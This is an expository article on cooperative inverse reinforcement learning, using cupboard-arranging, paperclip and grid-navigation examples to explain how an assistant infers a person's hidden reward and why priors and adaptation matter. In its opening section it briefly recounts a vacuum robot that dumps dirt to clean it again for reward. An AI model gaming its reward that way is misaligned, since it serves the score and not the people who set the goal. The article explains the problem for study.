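# Assistance as Collaborative Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Why Assistants Need a Good Starting Point and Fast Adaptation

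## The problem of helping someone whose goal is unknown

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of one agent helping another without knowing exactly what the other wants. The model is a game between a person and an assistant, which may be a robot or software. Both players receive the same score, which measures how well things turn out by the person's standards, but only the person knows those standards. Researchers also call this an assistance game. CIRL came out of work on value alignment, the problem of making a machine's objectives match those of the people it serves.

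### A cupboard and a correction

Household chores are a good first example because people disagree about how to do them. Newman's (2024) doctoral thesis in robotics, *Assistive value alignment using in-situ naturalistic human behaviors*, points to the many online disputes over how to load a dishwasher, which persist even though many manufacturers print loading advice in the manual. One person may sort the dishes by size and another by material, and neither is making a mistake.

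*Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Newman, Paxton and colleagues, 2024) turns chores of this kind into a small task with some objects and some empty places, each of which holds one object. The person picks an object and the assistant puts it somewhere. If the place is wrong, the person moves the object to the right one, and then picks the next object. In the paper's illustration, the assistant puts a blue object on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom. The assistant concludes that this person keeps blue things on the bottom shelf, and it places the next similar object correctly.

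Newman and colleagues deliberately made the physical side of the task easy. Placing an object takes no time, the assistant can see every object and every place, and the person corrects each mistake at once. The remaining difficulty is that the assistant doesn't know what the person wants. Five objects can fill five places in 120 ways, and ten objects can fill ten places in more than 3.6 million. Which arrangement is right depends only on the person's preference. In most robotics rearrangement benchmarks, by contrast, researchers give the robot the finished arrangement as its target.

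Asking the person to write the preference down is unreliable, partly because people are bad at it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns a reward each time it cleans up dirt. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, forever. Newman adds that a home contains things no general instruction would foresee, such as the crystal glasses a couple received as a wedding present. Even a preference stated accurately last month may since have changed.

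### Rewards, policies and beliefs

A reward function assigns a number to each thing that can happen, with higher numbers for things the person likes better. For the cupboard, it can be a table with one entry for each pairing of an object and a place. Newman uses tables like this to simulate preferences, with entries between −1 and 1. The table has 25 entries for five objects and five places, and 625 for 25 of each. These numbers are the goal parameters, written θ, and they specify what the person wants.

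A Markov decision process (MDP) places the reward function in a world where actions have consequences. It consists of:

- a set of states, which here record what sits where and which object the person has just picked;
- a set of actions, here the places where the assistant could put that object;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action alone;
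- the reward function;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps in the future count γᵗ times as much as the same reward now.

A policy specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. If the assistant had the table, the cupboard would be a very easy MDP to solve. The assistant would put each object where it scores best, with some adjustments when two objects score best in the same place.

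The assistant does not have the table, so it faces a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see the whole state. Newman and colleagues treat θ as hidden and the objects and places as visible. *NOPA* (2023), a method for home assistants, does the same. The helper and the person both see the world, and the helper has to infer the person's goal. In the household benchmark that *MindZero* (2026) uses, the surroundings are partly hidden too, and the helper has to work out which objects the person needs, how many, and where they should go.

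In place of θ the assistant has a belief, a probability distribution over the values θ might take. The belief it holds before the person has done anything is the prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) has about the smallest example possible. A person and a robot build with blocks, and the person has one of two target shapes in mind, so the robot's belief comes down to a single number, the probability of the first shape. The robot revises that number after every action by the person. It does so by Bayes' rule:

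new belief in θ ∝ (probability of the person's action if θ were true) × (old belief in θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The assistant calculates the right-hand side for every candidate θ, then rescales the results so they add up to one.

To illustrate the rule, suppose an assistant arranging a cupboard considers three possible preferences equally likely, and the person acts on the true one nine times out of ten and otherwise makes a mistake. The assistant puts a blue mug on the top shelf, and the person moves it to the bottom.

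| Possible preference | Belief before | Chance of this correction | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue things on the bottom, the rest on top | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Mugs on the bottom, plates on top | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| Plates on the bottom, mugs on top | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

If the next object is another blue mug, the assistant can be about 95% sure that it goes on the bottom. If it is a blue plate, the odds are only 53 to 47, because the correction could have been about the color or about the mug. One correction is therefore not enough to conclude that "this person keeps blue things on the bottom", and some of the support has to come from the prior. If the assistant had started by assuming that only 20% of people sort by color, with the rest split evenly between the other two preferences, the same correction would have left it 62% sure that mugs go on the bottom, and it would have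 put the plate on top.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for good behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from observed behavior and infers the reward function behind it. Usually, more than one reward function fits. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behavior optimal, so it fits every observation without explaining it. IRL methods therefore need a principle for choosing among the reward functions that fit, and an assumption about how people act when they want something. In the table above, that assumption was the nine-in-ten figure.

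### Why it is not enough to watch, infer and copy

A simple way to build a helpful machine with IRL is to have it observe a person, infer the person's reward function, and adopt that function as its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two flaws in this approach and use coffee as an example to explain both.

A robot can often infer from a person's morning behavior, using inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), that the person wants coffee. If it then adopts the person's reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself instead of fetching it for the person. The designer can easily fix this by giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximize the person's reward. Anything the robot learns about θ then only makes it better at pursuing that objective. The distinction matters when the reward depends on who gets something, such as who drinks the coffee or who gets to sit down.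 It matters little when the robot is arranging a cupboard, because the mug ends up on the same shelf whether the robot or the person prefers it there.

The other flaw is harder to fix. Standard IRL assumes that the robot only watches while the person does the task efficiently, as if the robot weren't there. This is an inefficient way to teach, and it leaves out instruction by the person and questions or practice by the robot. Someone who wanted a robot to learn to make coffee would explain the steps, show it where the backup supplies are, and tell it what to do if the pot has been on the heating plate too long. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a pot under guidance, even if the coffee turned out undrinkable.

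The cupboard example shows how much information efficient behavior can fail to give the assistant. After the blue mug, the assistant cannot tell whether the person's preference is about color or about mugs. If the person next picks a second blue mug, the assistant puts it on the bottom shelf, the person leaves it there, and the two explanations remain equally likely, at just under 50% each. If the person picks the blue plate instead, the assistant tries the bottom shelf, the person moves the plate to the top, and the probability of the mug explanation rises from 47% to 89%. Either order works for putting the dishes away, but a person who also wants the assistant to learn the preference should pick the plate next.

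Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in some games the person does best by accepting a smaller immediate reward to give the robot more information. Because the result concerns ideal players, it does not establish that real people behave this way, and an assistant that wrongly treats every action as a lesson could also make mistakes. But the result does make it questionable to assume that a person who knows the robot is watching, and stands to gain from what it learns, will act as though it were absent.

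### One game, several names

Researchers described assistants that must discover a person's hidden goal well before the name CIRL existed. In a 2007 conference paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues proposed an "assistant POMDP" whose hidden state is the person's goal. They had in mind uses as different as organizing office work and helping people with dementia. In a longer journal version with the same title, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) already listed adapting to the person over time among the abilities an assistant needs. They also showed that choosing the best assistance is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a certain outcome, which means that nobody knows how to solve the problem quickly in general.

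Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the word "cooperative" in 2016. They regard Fern and colleagues' earlier model as a special case of their game in which θ stands for a particular goal state. For them, the important difference is that the person in CIRL is a second player, who chooses actions with the assistant in mind and so has a reason to teach. Fern and colleagues treated the person as part of the environment, whose behavior the assistant had to predict.

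Later writers use the names interchangeably. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives CIRL as another name for the assistance-game framework. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues) uses "collaborative" in one place and "cooperative" in others, citing the same 2016 paper for both.

Newman's work is inconsistent about where its formulation of assistance comes from. In their May 2024 conference paper, Newman and colleagues present a "novel formulation" of assistance as *collaborative* inverse reinforcement learning and do not cite the 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In the thesis, dated September 2024, Newman describes the same rearrangement task as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning problem and credits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, though the chapter based on the conference paper keeps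 the old wording, including the claim of novelty. The credit is right, because the shared reward that only the person knows and the assistant that has to infer it from what the person does were both in place by 2016.

Newman and colleagues make a narrower contribution. They formulate the game for household rearrangement, with the person's corrections as the evidence, and connect it to an argument about how an assistant should start and how it should change. NOPA had already addressed home assistance the year before. In one respect, their version moves back toward the 2007 model. They reason that nobody can program the person, so they optimize only the assistant and take the person's behavior as given. This makes the person part of the environment again, and the model no longer gives them an incentive to teach the assistant. That may matter little in a task where the person reliably corrects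 every error.

### The central claim and the decisions behind it

Newman and colleagues argue that an assistant must be well-initialized, meaning that its first guesses should already suit the people it is likely to meet, because it has to act before it has learned anything about the person it is helping. It must also be adaptable, meaning that it can revise those guesses quickly while the two work together, because past data cannot cover every preference and preferences change over time.

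The blue plate example shows why an assistant needs both a good prior and fast adaptation. An assistant with a poor prior misreads the first correction, and if it also updates slowly, it keeps misreading later ones. Changing goals make the problem harder. *COOPERA* (2025) simulates a household in which a robot helps the same person over five days without receiving commands. The person's goals change during the day with habits, traits and earlier activities, so an assistant that settled on one answer in the first hour would soon be out of date. But the designers built changing goals into the simulation, and Newman and colleagues also tested on simulated people, so it is unclear how well the claim holds for real people.

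Anyone who sets out to build such an assistant has to make a series of decisions, each of which limits the ones after it:

1. How to set up the game: what each player sees and knows, and who moves when.
2. What form the person's goal can take. An assistant that considers only color and type will never discover that someone sorts the cupboard by who gave them the dishes.
3. What to assume about how the person acts, and so what a correction, a choice or a silence is evidence of.
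4. How much to rely on the starting point and how much on adaptation, given the time and computing power available while the person waits.
5. Which methods to use for building that starting point and for updating it.
6. When the assistant should act on its belief, when it should ask, and when it should leave the matter to the person.
7. How to test whether the person is actually better off with the assistant than without it.

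## Writing assistance as a game with a hidden goal

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a Markov game with two players, a person and a robot, who receive the same reward. A Markov game is an MDP with more than one player, where the next state depends on all the players' actions. The table lists the parts of the game and shows what each one is in the cupboard task.

| Part | Meaning | In the cupboard |
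|---|---|---|
| S | the states of the world | what sits where, and which object the person has just picked |
| Aᴴ | the person's actions | pick an object, move a misplaced one, or do nothing |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | put the picked object in one of the places, or do nothing |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of each next state | objects always end up where a player puts them |
| Θ | the possible goal parameters θ | every table of scores for pairs of objects and places |
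| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward that both players share | the score that θ gives to the placement |
| P₀(s, θ) | the prior over starting states and θ | how common each preference is, and in what kind of cupboard |
| γ | the discount factor | how much later placements count |

The prior covers the starting state and θ together because the two can be related. For example, a half-full cupboard is evidence about its owner. Shah builds a method on this idea in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*. People arrange their surroundings before a robot arrives, so the robot can infer some of what they want before it sees anyone act.

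The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both players see the current state and choose their actions simultaneously. Both receive the reward that θ assigns to that state and those actions, each sees what the other did, and the transition rule produces the next state. For a task with turns, the designer gives the waiting player only one action, which does nothing. Suppose θ assigns the blue mug a reward of 0.8 on the bottom shelf and −0.4 on the top. The person picks the mug while the assistant waits, then the assistant puts it on top while the person waits, and both receive −0.4. On the next turn, the person moves the mug down.

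The robot never sees the −0.4 it earns. In the formal definition, the robot's policy takes only past states and actions as input, while the person's policy also takes θ. If the robot could see its score, it could read an entry of θ directly from it. The reward is therefore used to judge the robot, but during play the robot can learn about θ only from the person's behavior. The best pair of policies has the highest expected sum of discounted rewards, averaged over all the people and situations in P₀.

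### Why a shared reward leads to teaching and learning

Teaching and learning both follow from the rewards, although the definition has no term for either. The person's total reward includes rewards from the robot's later actions, so an action that improves the robot's belief about θ can be worth more to the person than the action with the best immediate result. The robot's total reward depends on the true θ, so the robot gains from any information that would make it choose differently. Its reward is not calculated from its own estimate of θ or from the person's approval. For this reason, *AssistanceZero* (2025), a method for training assistants at a larger scale, lists the lack of an incentive to deceive among the advantages of assistance games.

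Research on optimal teaching looks for the examples that train a learner most efficiently. In CIRL, efficient learning is only a by-product of maximizing the shared reward. Teaching usually reduces that reward at first, so the person should teach only as much as the robot's later choices will make up for.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the game as a formal definition of the value alignment problem. They compare it with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs incentives for an employee who has desires of their own. A robot in a CIRL game has no other desires. If its designers could write down the right reward function, they could program it in, so all of the misalignment comes from the robot's ignorance of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should build machines that provably converge on the right purpose, rather than put a specific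 purpose into them. Newman (2024) applies the same view to robots that help people with physical tasks, and adds that a designer has to specify who is involved, the space they share and the relative timing of their actions.

Treating alignment as a problem of missing information requires assuming that θ stays the same throughout the game, the person knows it exactly, both players start from the same prior, and the true θ is in Θ. If any of these assumptions fails, a robot can play its part in the game perfectly and still serve the person badly.

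### From two players to one planner

A general problem with two cooperating players, each of whom sees things the other does not, is a decentralized POMDP (Dec-POMDP). These problems are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take doubly exponential time, because each player has to allow for everything the other might have seen. If a player can privately observe any one of ten things at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible private histories after 20 steps.

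CIRL games avoid most of this because the states and actions are public. The only private information is θ, which the person receives once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can therefore use a construction by Nayyar and colleagues, in which an imaginary coordinator sees the public information but not θ. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule that lists one action for every possible θ. The person then takes the action listed for their own θ.

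The coordinator is a single decision maker with a partly hidden state, so its problem is an ordinary POMDP. Each hidden state is a pair (s, θ), so there are |S|·|Θ| hidden states. A world with 1,000 states and three candidate preferences has 3,000 hidden states, however long the game lasts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward, so solving the simpler problem sacrifices no reward.

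The simpler problem can still be very hard, because the coordinator must choose from so many rules at every step. If the person has three actions and θ has 101 candidate values, there are 3¹⁰¹ rules, or about 10⁴⁸. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the larger action space and see the result partly as a justification for approximate methods.

The reduction also shows that the robot doesn't need to remember the full history of the game. Two histories that end in the same state with the same belief about θ have the same prospects from then on, so there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief. For example, an assistant that has put away forty dishes doesn't need to remember any of them as long as it keeps the probabilities it has assigned to the values of θ.

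To compute those probabilities, the robot has to know the person's whole policy, because how an action changes the belief depends on what the person would have done under every other θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. The coordinator knows the person's policy because it assigns both policies. For two real players, the optimal pair is the best they could do if they agreed on their policies before the person learned θ, which a person and a newly unpacked household robot have not done.

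### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example small enough to solve by hand. A person and a robot make office supplies, and the person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each, and the game ends. The robot initially considers all values of θ equally likely, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

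The robot's turn is easier to analyze because the robot will learn nothing more, so only its average estimate of θ matters. If that average is m, the expected value of making 90 staples is 90(1 − m) and that of making 90 paperclips is 90m, while making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever θ is. The robot should make the mixture when m lies between 4/9 and 5/9, and otherwise make 90 of whichever item the person probably prefers. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that has to act alone after its lessons end does best by behaving as if θ equaled the mean of its belief.

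Standard IRL assumes an expert demonstration, in which the person takes the action with the best immediate reward. An expert with θ below ½ makes two staples, an expert with θ above ½ makes two paperclips, and only an expert with θ at exactly ½ makes one of each. A robot that expects this infers from two staples that θ is between 0 and ½, with an average of ¼, so it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it infers that θ is ½ and makes 50 of each.

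A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples slightly better. Making two staples brings 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 at once and 90 × 0.51 = 45.90 from the robot, for a total of 46.92. Making one of each brings 1 at once and 50 from the robot, for a total of 51. The person gets 0.02 less on their own turn this way, but 4.10 more on the robot's.

The same comparison works for every θ. Two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ, and one of each to 51. The mixture beats staples when

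51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), so θ ≥ 41/92 ≈ 0.446,

and it beats paperclips when

51 ≥ 92θ, so θ ≤ 51/92 ≈ 0.554.

A person who takes the robot into account therefore makes one of each for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92. If the robot learns that the person behaves this way, it has no reason to change its response, because two staples now imply an average θ of about 0.22, which still calls for 90 staples, and one of each still implies an average of ½. Neither player can do better by switching, so their strategies are in equilibrium. This example proves the theorem that expert demonstration is not, in general, the best way to teach, even when the learner expects an expert.

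The theorem only establishes that such games exist. We can calculate how much teaching is worth in this game by averaging over all values of θ. The table also includes a rule that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use as an illustration, in which the person makes one of each whenever θ is in the middle third of its range. Regret is how far the average falls below 69.28, which is what the person and robot would average if the robot knew θ from the start.

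| Person's rule | Makes one of each when θ is | Robot's average θ after two staples | Average total reward | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | exactly ½ | 0.25 | 69.00 | 0.28 |
| Equal thirds | ⅓ to ⅔ | 0.17 | 68.11 | 1.17 |
| Best response | 41/92 to 51/92 | 0.22 | 69.27 | 0.01 |

Teaching removes nearly all of the regret, but the regret was already so small that the total reward rises by less than half a percent. Of the three rules, the equal-thirds rule gives the robot the most information about θ but earns the least reward. With θ = 0.35, it leads the robot to make a mixture worth 50 when 90 staples would have been worth 58.5. The extra information distinguishes between values of θ for which the robot should have acted the same way.

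The theory assumes that the players agree on a convention, and the example can also show why that matters. Two sensible conventions can be almost equally good, but a mismatch between them can still ruin the result. Suppose there are no mixtures, so the person can make only two of a kind, and the players have agreed on a reversed code in which two paperclips mean "I prefer staples". They would average 68, compared with 69 under the natural code, and neither could gain by abandoning the reversed code alone. But if the person acts naturally while the robot expects the reversed code, the robot always makes the wrong item and the average drops to 24.

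Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave this coordination problem to future work. They concede that nobody can program a person to follow an agreed policy, but they think the optimal pair of policies might help train people to be better teachers. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* studies a version in which the two players play many times and have to learn to work together. It measures their success by "assistance regret", the gap between the reward they accumulate and what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

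### Teaching a robot to find its way on a grid

In realistic tasks nobody can list all the person's options and compare them as above, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate way to compute good demonstrations and tested it on simulated navigation. For the first half of each game, the simulated person steers the robot around a grid while the robot watches. For the second half, the robot starts from a random square and moves on its own. Each square has a few features, which measure how close it is to certain known points. The reward is a sum of those features weighted by θ, with each weight drawn at random between −1 and 1.

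The robot infers θ with maximum-entropy IRL, a method that looks for weights under which a person would be expected to collect the features that the demonstration collected. A person who knows this can choose the path τ that maximizes

φ(τ)·θ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the path, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone whose weights are θ. The first term is the reward for the path. The second is a penalty for any difference between the path's feature totals and those the robot would expect given the true weights, and η sets how much that penalty counts. When η is zero, the result is an expert demonstration.

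In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example, the expert goes straight to the best area and stays there. The robot learns little beyond where the reward is highest, which is a handicap when it later starts somewhere else. The instructive demonstrator visits both high-reward areas, so the robot's estimate of the rewards across the grid is much more accurate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the two kinds of demonstration on the same 500 randomly drawn sets of weights, with either 3 or 10 features. Instructive demonstrations gave lower regret and did better on two measures of how close the inferred reward was to the true one. All three differences were significant (p < 0.0001). On the two measures of closeness, the advantage was larger with 3 features than with 10, which they take to mean that a reward with fewer parameters is easier to teach.

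They then varied λ, which sets how close to optimal the robot expects the person's behavior to be. At λ = 0 the robot treats behavior as random and learns nothing from it. At very high λ it expects perfect behavior, and since many different θ share the same best path, a demonstrator can't show the robot which θ is true. Regret was lowest at intermediate λ, where the robot expected the person to be good but somewhat noisy. The paperclip game has the same problem when the robot expects perfect behavior, because experts with θ = 0.1 and θ = 0.4 both make two staples.

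No people took part in these experiments. The simulated demonstrator knew θ exactly and knew which algorithm the robot was running, and the λ result was obtained only with instructive demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still conclude that designers should expect experienced users to give demonstrations that teach quickly. The experiment shows that such users would have good reason to do so. Research on pedagogic people and pragmatic robots examines whether they do, and how a robot should interpret their demonstrations if they do.

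### Holding the person's behavior fixed

Most people who build assistants avoid the two-player problem by assuming that they already know how a person with a given θ behaves. They write down a policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), which gives the probability of each of the person's actions, and leave it alone. The game then becomes an assistance POMDP, with the robot as the only decision maker:

- The hidden state is still the pair (s, θ).
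- The actions are now just the robot's own, so the 10⁴⁸ rules disappear.
- The next state depends on the robot's action and on what the person is likely to do: the probability of s′ is the sum, over all the person's actions, of πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) · T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ).
- The robot updates its belief by Bayes' rule as before, with πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) as the probability of the person's action.

According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, many IRL algorithms amount to the belief update of a robot in this game responding to one fixed policy, usually that of an expert who may make some mistakes.

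Fern and colleagues had built their model this way from the start. Fern and Tadepalli named it the hidden-goal MDP in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The person picks one goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and then takes turns with the assistant. The person's policy need not be good, but in the basic model it depends only on the current state and the goal. One can think of the model as a set of ordinary MDPs, one for each goal, with the assistant placed in one of them without knowing which.

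Fern and colleagues found that the problem is PSPACE-complete even when every action has a deterministic outcome, whereas POMDPs with deterministic outcomes are only NP-complete. The difference arises because the person's policy can contain all the randomness. The proof uses a person who moves at random and reveals almost nothing about the goal until the episode is over. Fern and colleagues call such cases pathological compared with those likely to arise in practice. Someone looking for a folder, for example, reveals more about which one they want with every click.

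Fern and colleagues therefore also studied an easier version, the helper-action MDP. In it, the person is roughly competent alone, accepts help whenever it is useful, and loses nothing when it isn't. A short-sighted assistant does nearly as well here as one that knows the goal, and its expected regret is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. They also tried more general methods with human participants in two game-like environments, and on a folder-navigation task. They report that the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort in all three domains with modest computation. They add that simpler solutions engineered for each domain could also have handled these tasks, but they wanted a single framework that would need less hand-engineering for each new domain.

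### Learning the reward first, or helping while learning

The usual alternative to an assistance POMDP is to learn the person's reward function first and then optimize it. Shah and colleagues argued against this separation in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). Part of their argument follows from the definitions. Learning first and acting later is a special kind of assistance game, one with a learning phase and a deployment phase, like the paperclip game. An assistant without that restriction could still choose to behave as if it had phases, so it can't do worse if it plans well and has the right human model.

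An assistant can do better if it is able to act while it is still learning, as the cupboard example shows. Suppose the assistant is unsure whether the person wants blue things or mugs on the bottom shelf, and the person has left the room. There is a blue mug and a blue plate to put away. The mug goes on the bottom shelf under either preference, so the assistant can put it away now and hold on to the plate until the person comes back. An assistant that has to finish learning before it acts would leave both on the counter, and one that has to stop learning before it acts would guess about the plate. If there were only blue mugs to put away, the assistant would have no reason to ask which preference is right, but a system whose only aim in the learning phase is to determine θ would ask anyway.

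*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies how an assistant should act before it is told what the person wants. In its "delayed specification" game, the person does nothing until some moment and then communicates the complete reward function. Reward learning alone gives no guidance before that moment, because the assistant has nothing to learn from. But the assistant can still do damage, for instance by throwing away something that the person turns out to want. The paper shows that the best behavior in the meantime trades off the reward the assistant can already expect against its ability to serve a range of possible reward functions later.

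Shah's work on learning preferences from the state of the world shows another problem with acting on an inferred reward. If a robot infers preferences from the way a room already looks, the inferred reward tends to favor keeping the room exactly as it is, because the method assumes that people have already arranged it to their liking. A robot that optimized this reward would move almost nothing. Shah proposes using the inference as a prior in an assistance model, where the robot maximizes a reward known only to the person and can revise its belief about that reward as they interact.

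Combining reward learning with acting makes planning harder. The assistant has to predict the consequences of its actions when the next state depends on what the person does and the reward depends on a θ it cannot see. *AssistanceZero* therefore trains a network to predict the person's actions and the reward, and plans with those predictions. A separately learned reward function is also easier to inspect before a robot acts on it. The argument that assistance can't do worse than learning the reward separately assumes an optimal assistant, so it gives no guarantee for one that is approximate or has the wrong idea of how people behave.

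### What a fixed person cannot do

The policy πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) depends only on the state and the goal, so it can't represent some ordinary human behavior. In the cupboard example, a person who wants to teach picks the blue plate next because the assistant can't yet tell whether they are sorting by color or by type. If the assistant already knew, the person might pick something else, so the choice depends on what the assistant believes. The policy also can't represent a user who puts the glasses away first because they have learned that the assistant always gets them wrong.

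Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026), in *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, describe two problems with treating the user as part of the environment. The guarantees of standard solution methods assume that the environment responds to a given action with the same probabilities every time, so they no longer hold if the user's habits change. It also becomes difficult to tell whether good results are due to the assistant or to the user, who may have learned to anticipate the assistant's poor choices and work around them.

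Gori and colleagues prefer an even more general game in which the two players' rewards may differ, since an assistant might, for example, aim at long-term benefits that the user tends to neglect. They accept that nobody can solve such a game in full generality and that designers have to simplify it. The problem reduces to designing the assistant if the user's policy is known, and to predicting the user if the assistant's policy is known. Both policies have to be learned together only when neither is known.

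*Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) tries learning both. It trains two programs together in grid worlds, where they must collect all the objects of one of two classes, but only the "principal" knows which class. In one experiment, nearly all of the joint reward came from the assistant's actions by the end of training. In another, the principal still earned 2.8 of the average joint reward of 4.7. The assistant clearly learned from its partner's behavior, but that partner was a program trained alongside it. A person new to the assistant may not share the conventions the two programs developed, which could lead to the same problem as the reversed code in the paperclip game.

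The simplification is sometimes harmless. In the paperclip game, the robot responds the same way to all three of the person's rules, so a robot built for an expert still benefits fully from a person who teaches. But the simplification can do serious damage when the person is still finding out what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that helps a simulated person choose repeatedly among options whose payoffs the person has to learn by trying them. When the robot had the right model of how the person learns, its assistance lowered regret for most of the learning strategies tested. When it assumed that the person already knew the best option and only made occasional mistakes, the result could be worse than no assistance.

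Properly modeling a person who is also learning takes a lot of computation. *post mortem ing my earliest ml research paper 7 years later*, a researcher's retrospective on an early project, compares this case with CIRL, where the hidden information is a single variable, the reward parameters, which researchers generally keep small. When the person is learning too, the hidden information is everything they might currently believe, given what they have observed so far. Finding the robot's best policy became the hard part of the project.

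A middle course is to give the fixed policy adjustable parts. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) models the person with two sets of parameters, one for their reward and one for their biases, and the assistant plans its advice without knowing either. The assistant can then learn that a person is too cautious, for example, and avoid mistaking that caution for a preference. The designer still has to decide in advance which rewards and biases are possible.

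## Deciding what counts as the person's goal

A CIRL game rests on six assumptions about the person's goal. The person has a reward function, knows it, keeps the same one throughout, and shares it with nobody else. The assistant can represent that function and initially gives it nonzero probability. Any of these assumptions can be false. The two about the assistant are the easiest to study, because an example with a cupboard and four dishes is enough to show what goes wrong when they fail.

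### When the assistant lacks the right feature

Suppose a person keeps fragile dishes on the top shelf, out of the children's reach, and sturdy ones on the bottom. The assistant can describe dishes only by color and size, so it considers four explanations, all equally likely at first: blue on top and white below, white on top and blue below, small on top and large below, or large on top and small below. As in the earlier example, it expects the person to follow the true preference nine times out of ten. The assistant puts each dish on the wrong shelf, and the person moves it to the right one. The table shows the assistant's belief after each correction.

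| Dish | Person moves it to | Blue on top | White on top | Small on top | Large on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small blue glass | top | 45% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| large blue plastic bowl | bottom | 9% | 9% | 81% | 1% |
| large white china platter | top | 5% | 45% | 45% | 5% |
| small white steel mug | bottom | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The assistant's first two mistakes are guesses at even odds. Those corrections leave it fairly sure that small things go on top, which makes it 90% sure that the platter belongs on the bottom. It is wrong, and that correction leaves it 90% sure that the mug belongs on top, which is also wrong. After the fourth correction its belief is back where it started. Four more dishes of the same kinds would repeat the cycle, so the user would see an assistant that never improves.

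The person was perfectly consistent, but each explanation fits only two of the four moves, and the assistant can measure that mismatch. If one of its explanations were true and the person erred one time in ten, there would be four or more misfits in eight dishes only about one time in 200. Some reward-learning methods estimate the person's error rate along with θ. Here they would estimate 50%, as if the person chose shelves at random, and the assistant would stop drawing conclusions from the corrections. That prevents confident mistakes, but a careless person would produce the same estimate.

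Adding fragility to the list solves the problem, provided it starts with some probability. If the two possible fragility rules each start with the same probability as each of the other four explanations, the right one reaches 95% after the same four dishes. If it starts at 1% and the original four share the rest, it reaches 45% after four dishes and over 98% after eight. Starting at one in a million delays the answer until about the sixteenth dish. A probability of zero never changes, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it. An assistant that can describe fragility but gives it no probability therefore behaves exactly like one that cannot describe it, so designers should give odd preferences a little starting probability.

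Another solution is to give every pair of object and place its own score, as Newman's simulated preferences do. Every arrangement of these four dishes then has a θ that fits it. But the assistant couldn't use the scores for one glass to predict where the next glass goes, so it would have to learn the place of each new dish separately.

### Asking about a neglected feature

An assistant can also have a feature on its list and still fail to learn how much the person cares about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and moves it past a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the distance to the laptop is unimportant or the person was too busy to control it. In the paper's model, each feature has a weight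 θᵢ and a level of attention βᵢ, and the demonstrations depend on the product βᵢθᵢ, so zero attention has the same effect on them as zero weight.

Their method relies on people keeping a feature fairly constant while they are controlling it. The robot measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations, compares this with simulated demonstrators who do or do not care about the feature, and picks the set of features that the person most probably neglected. Before this, a language model removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about in the task, partly because each extra feature doubles the number of possible sets. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from both batches, it relies on each mainly for the features that the person was attending to at the time.

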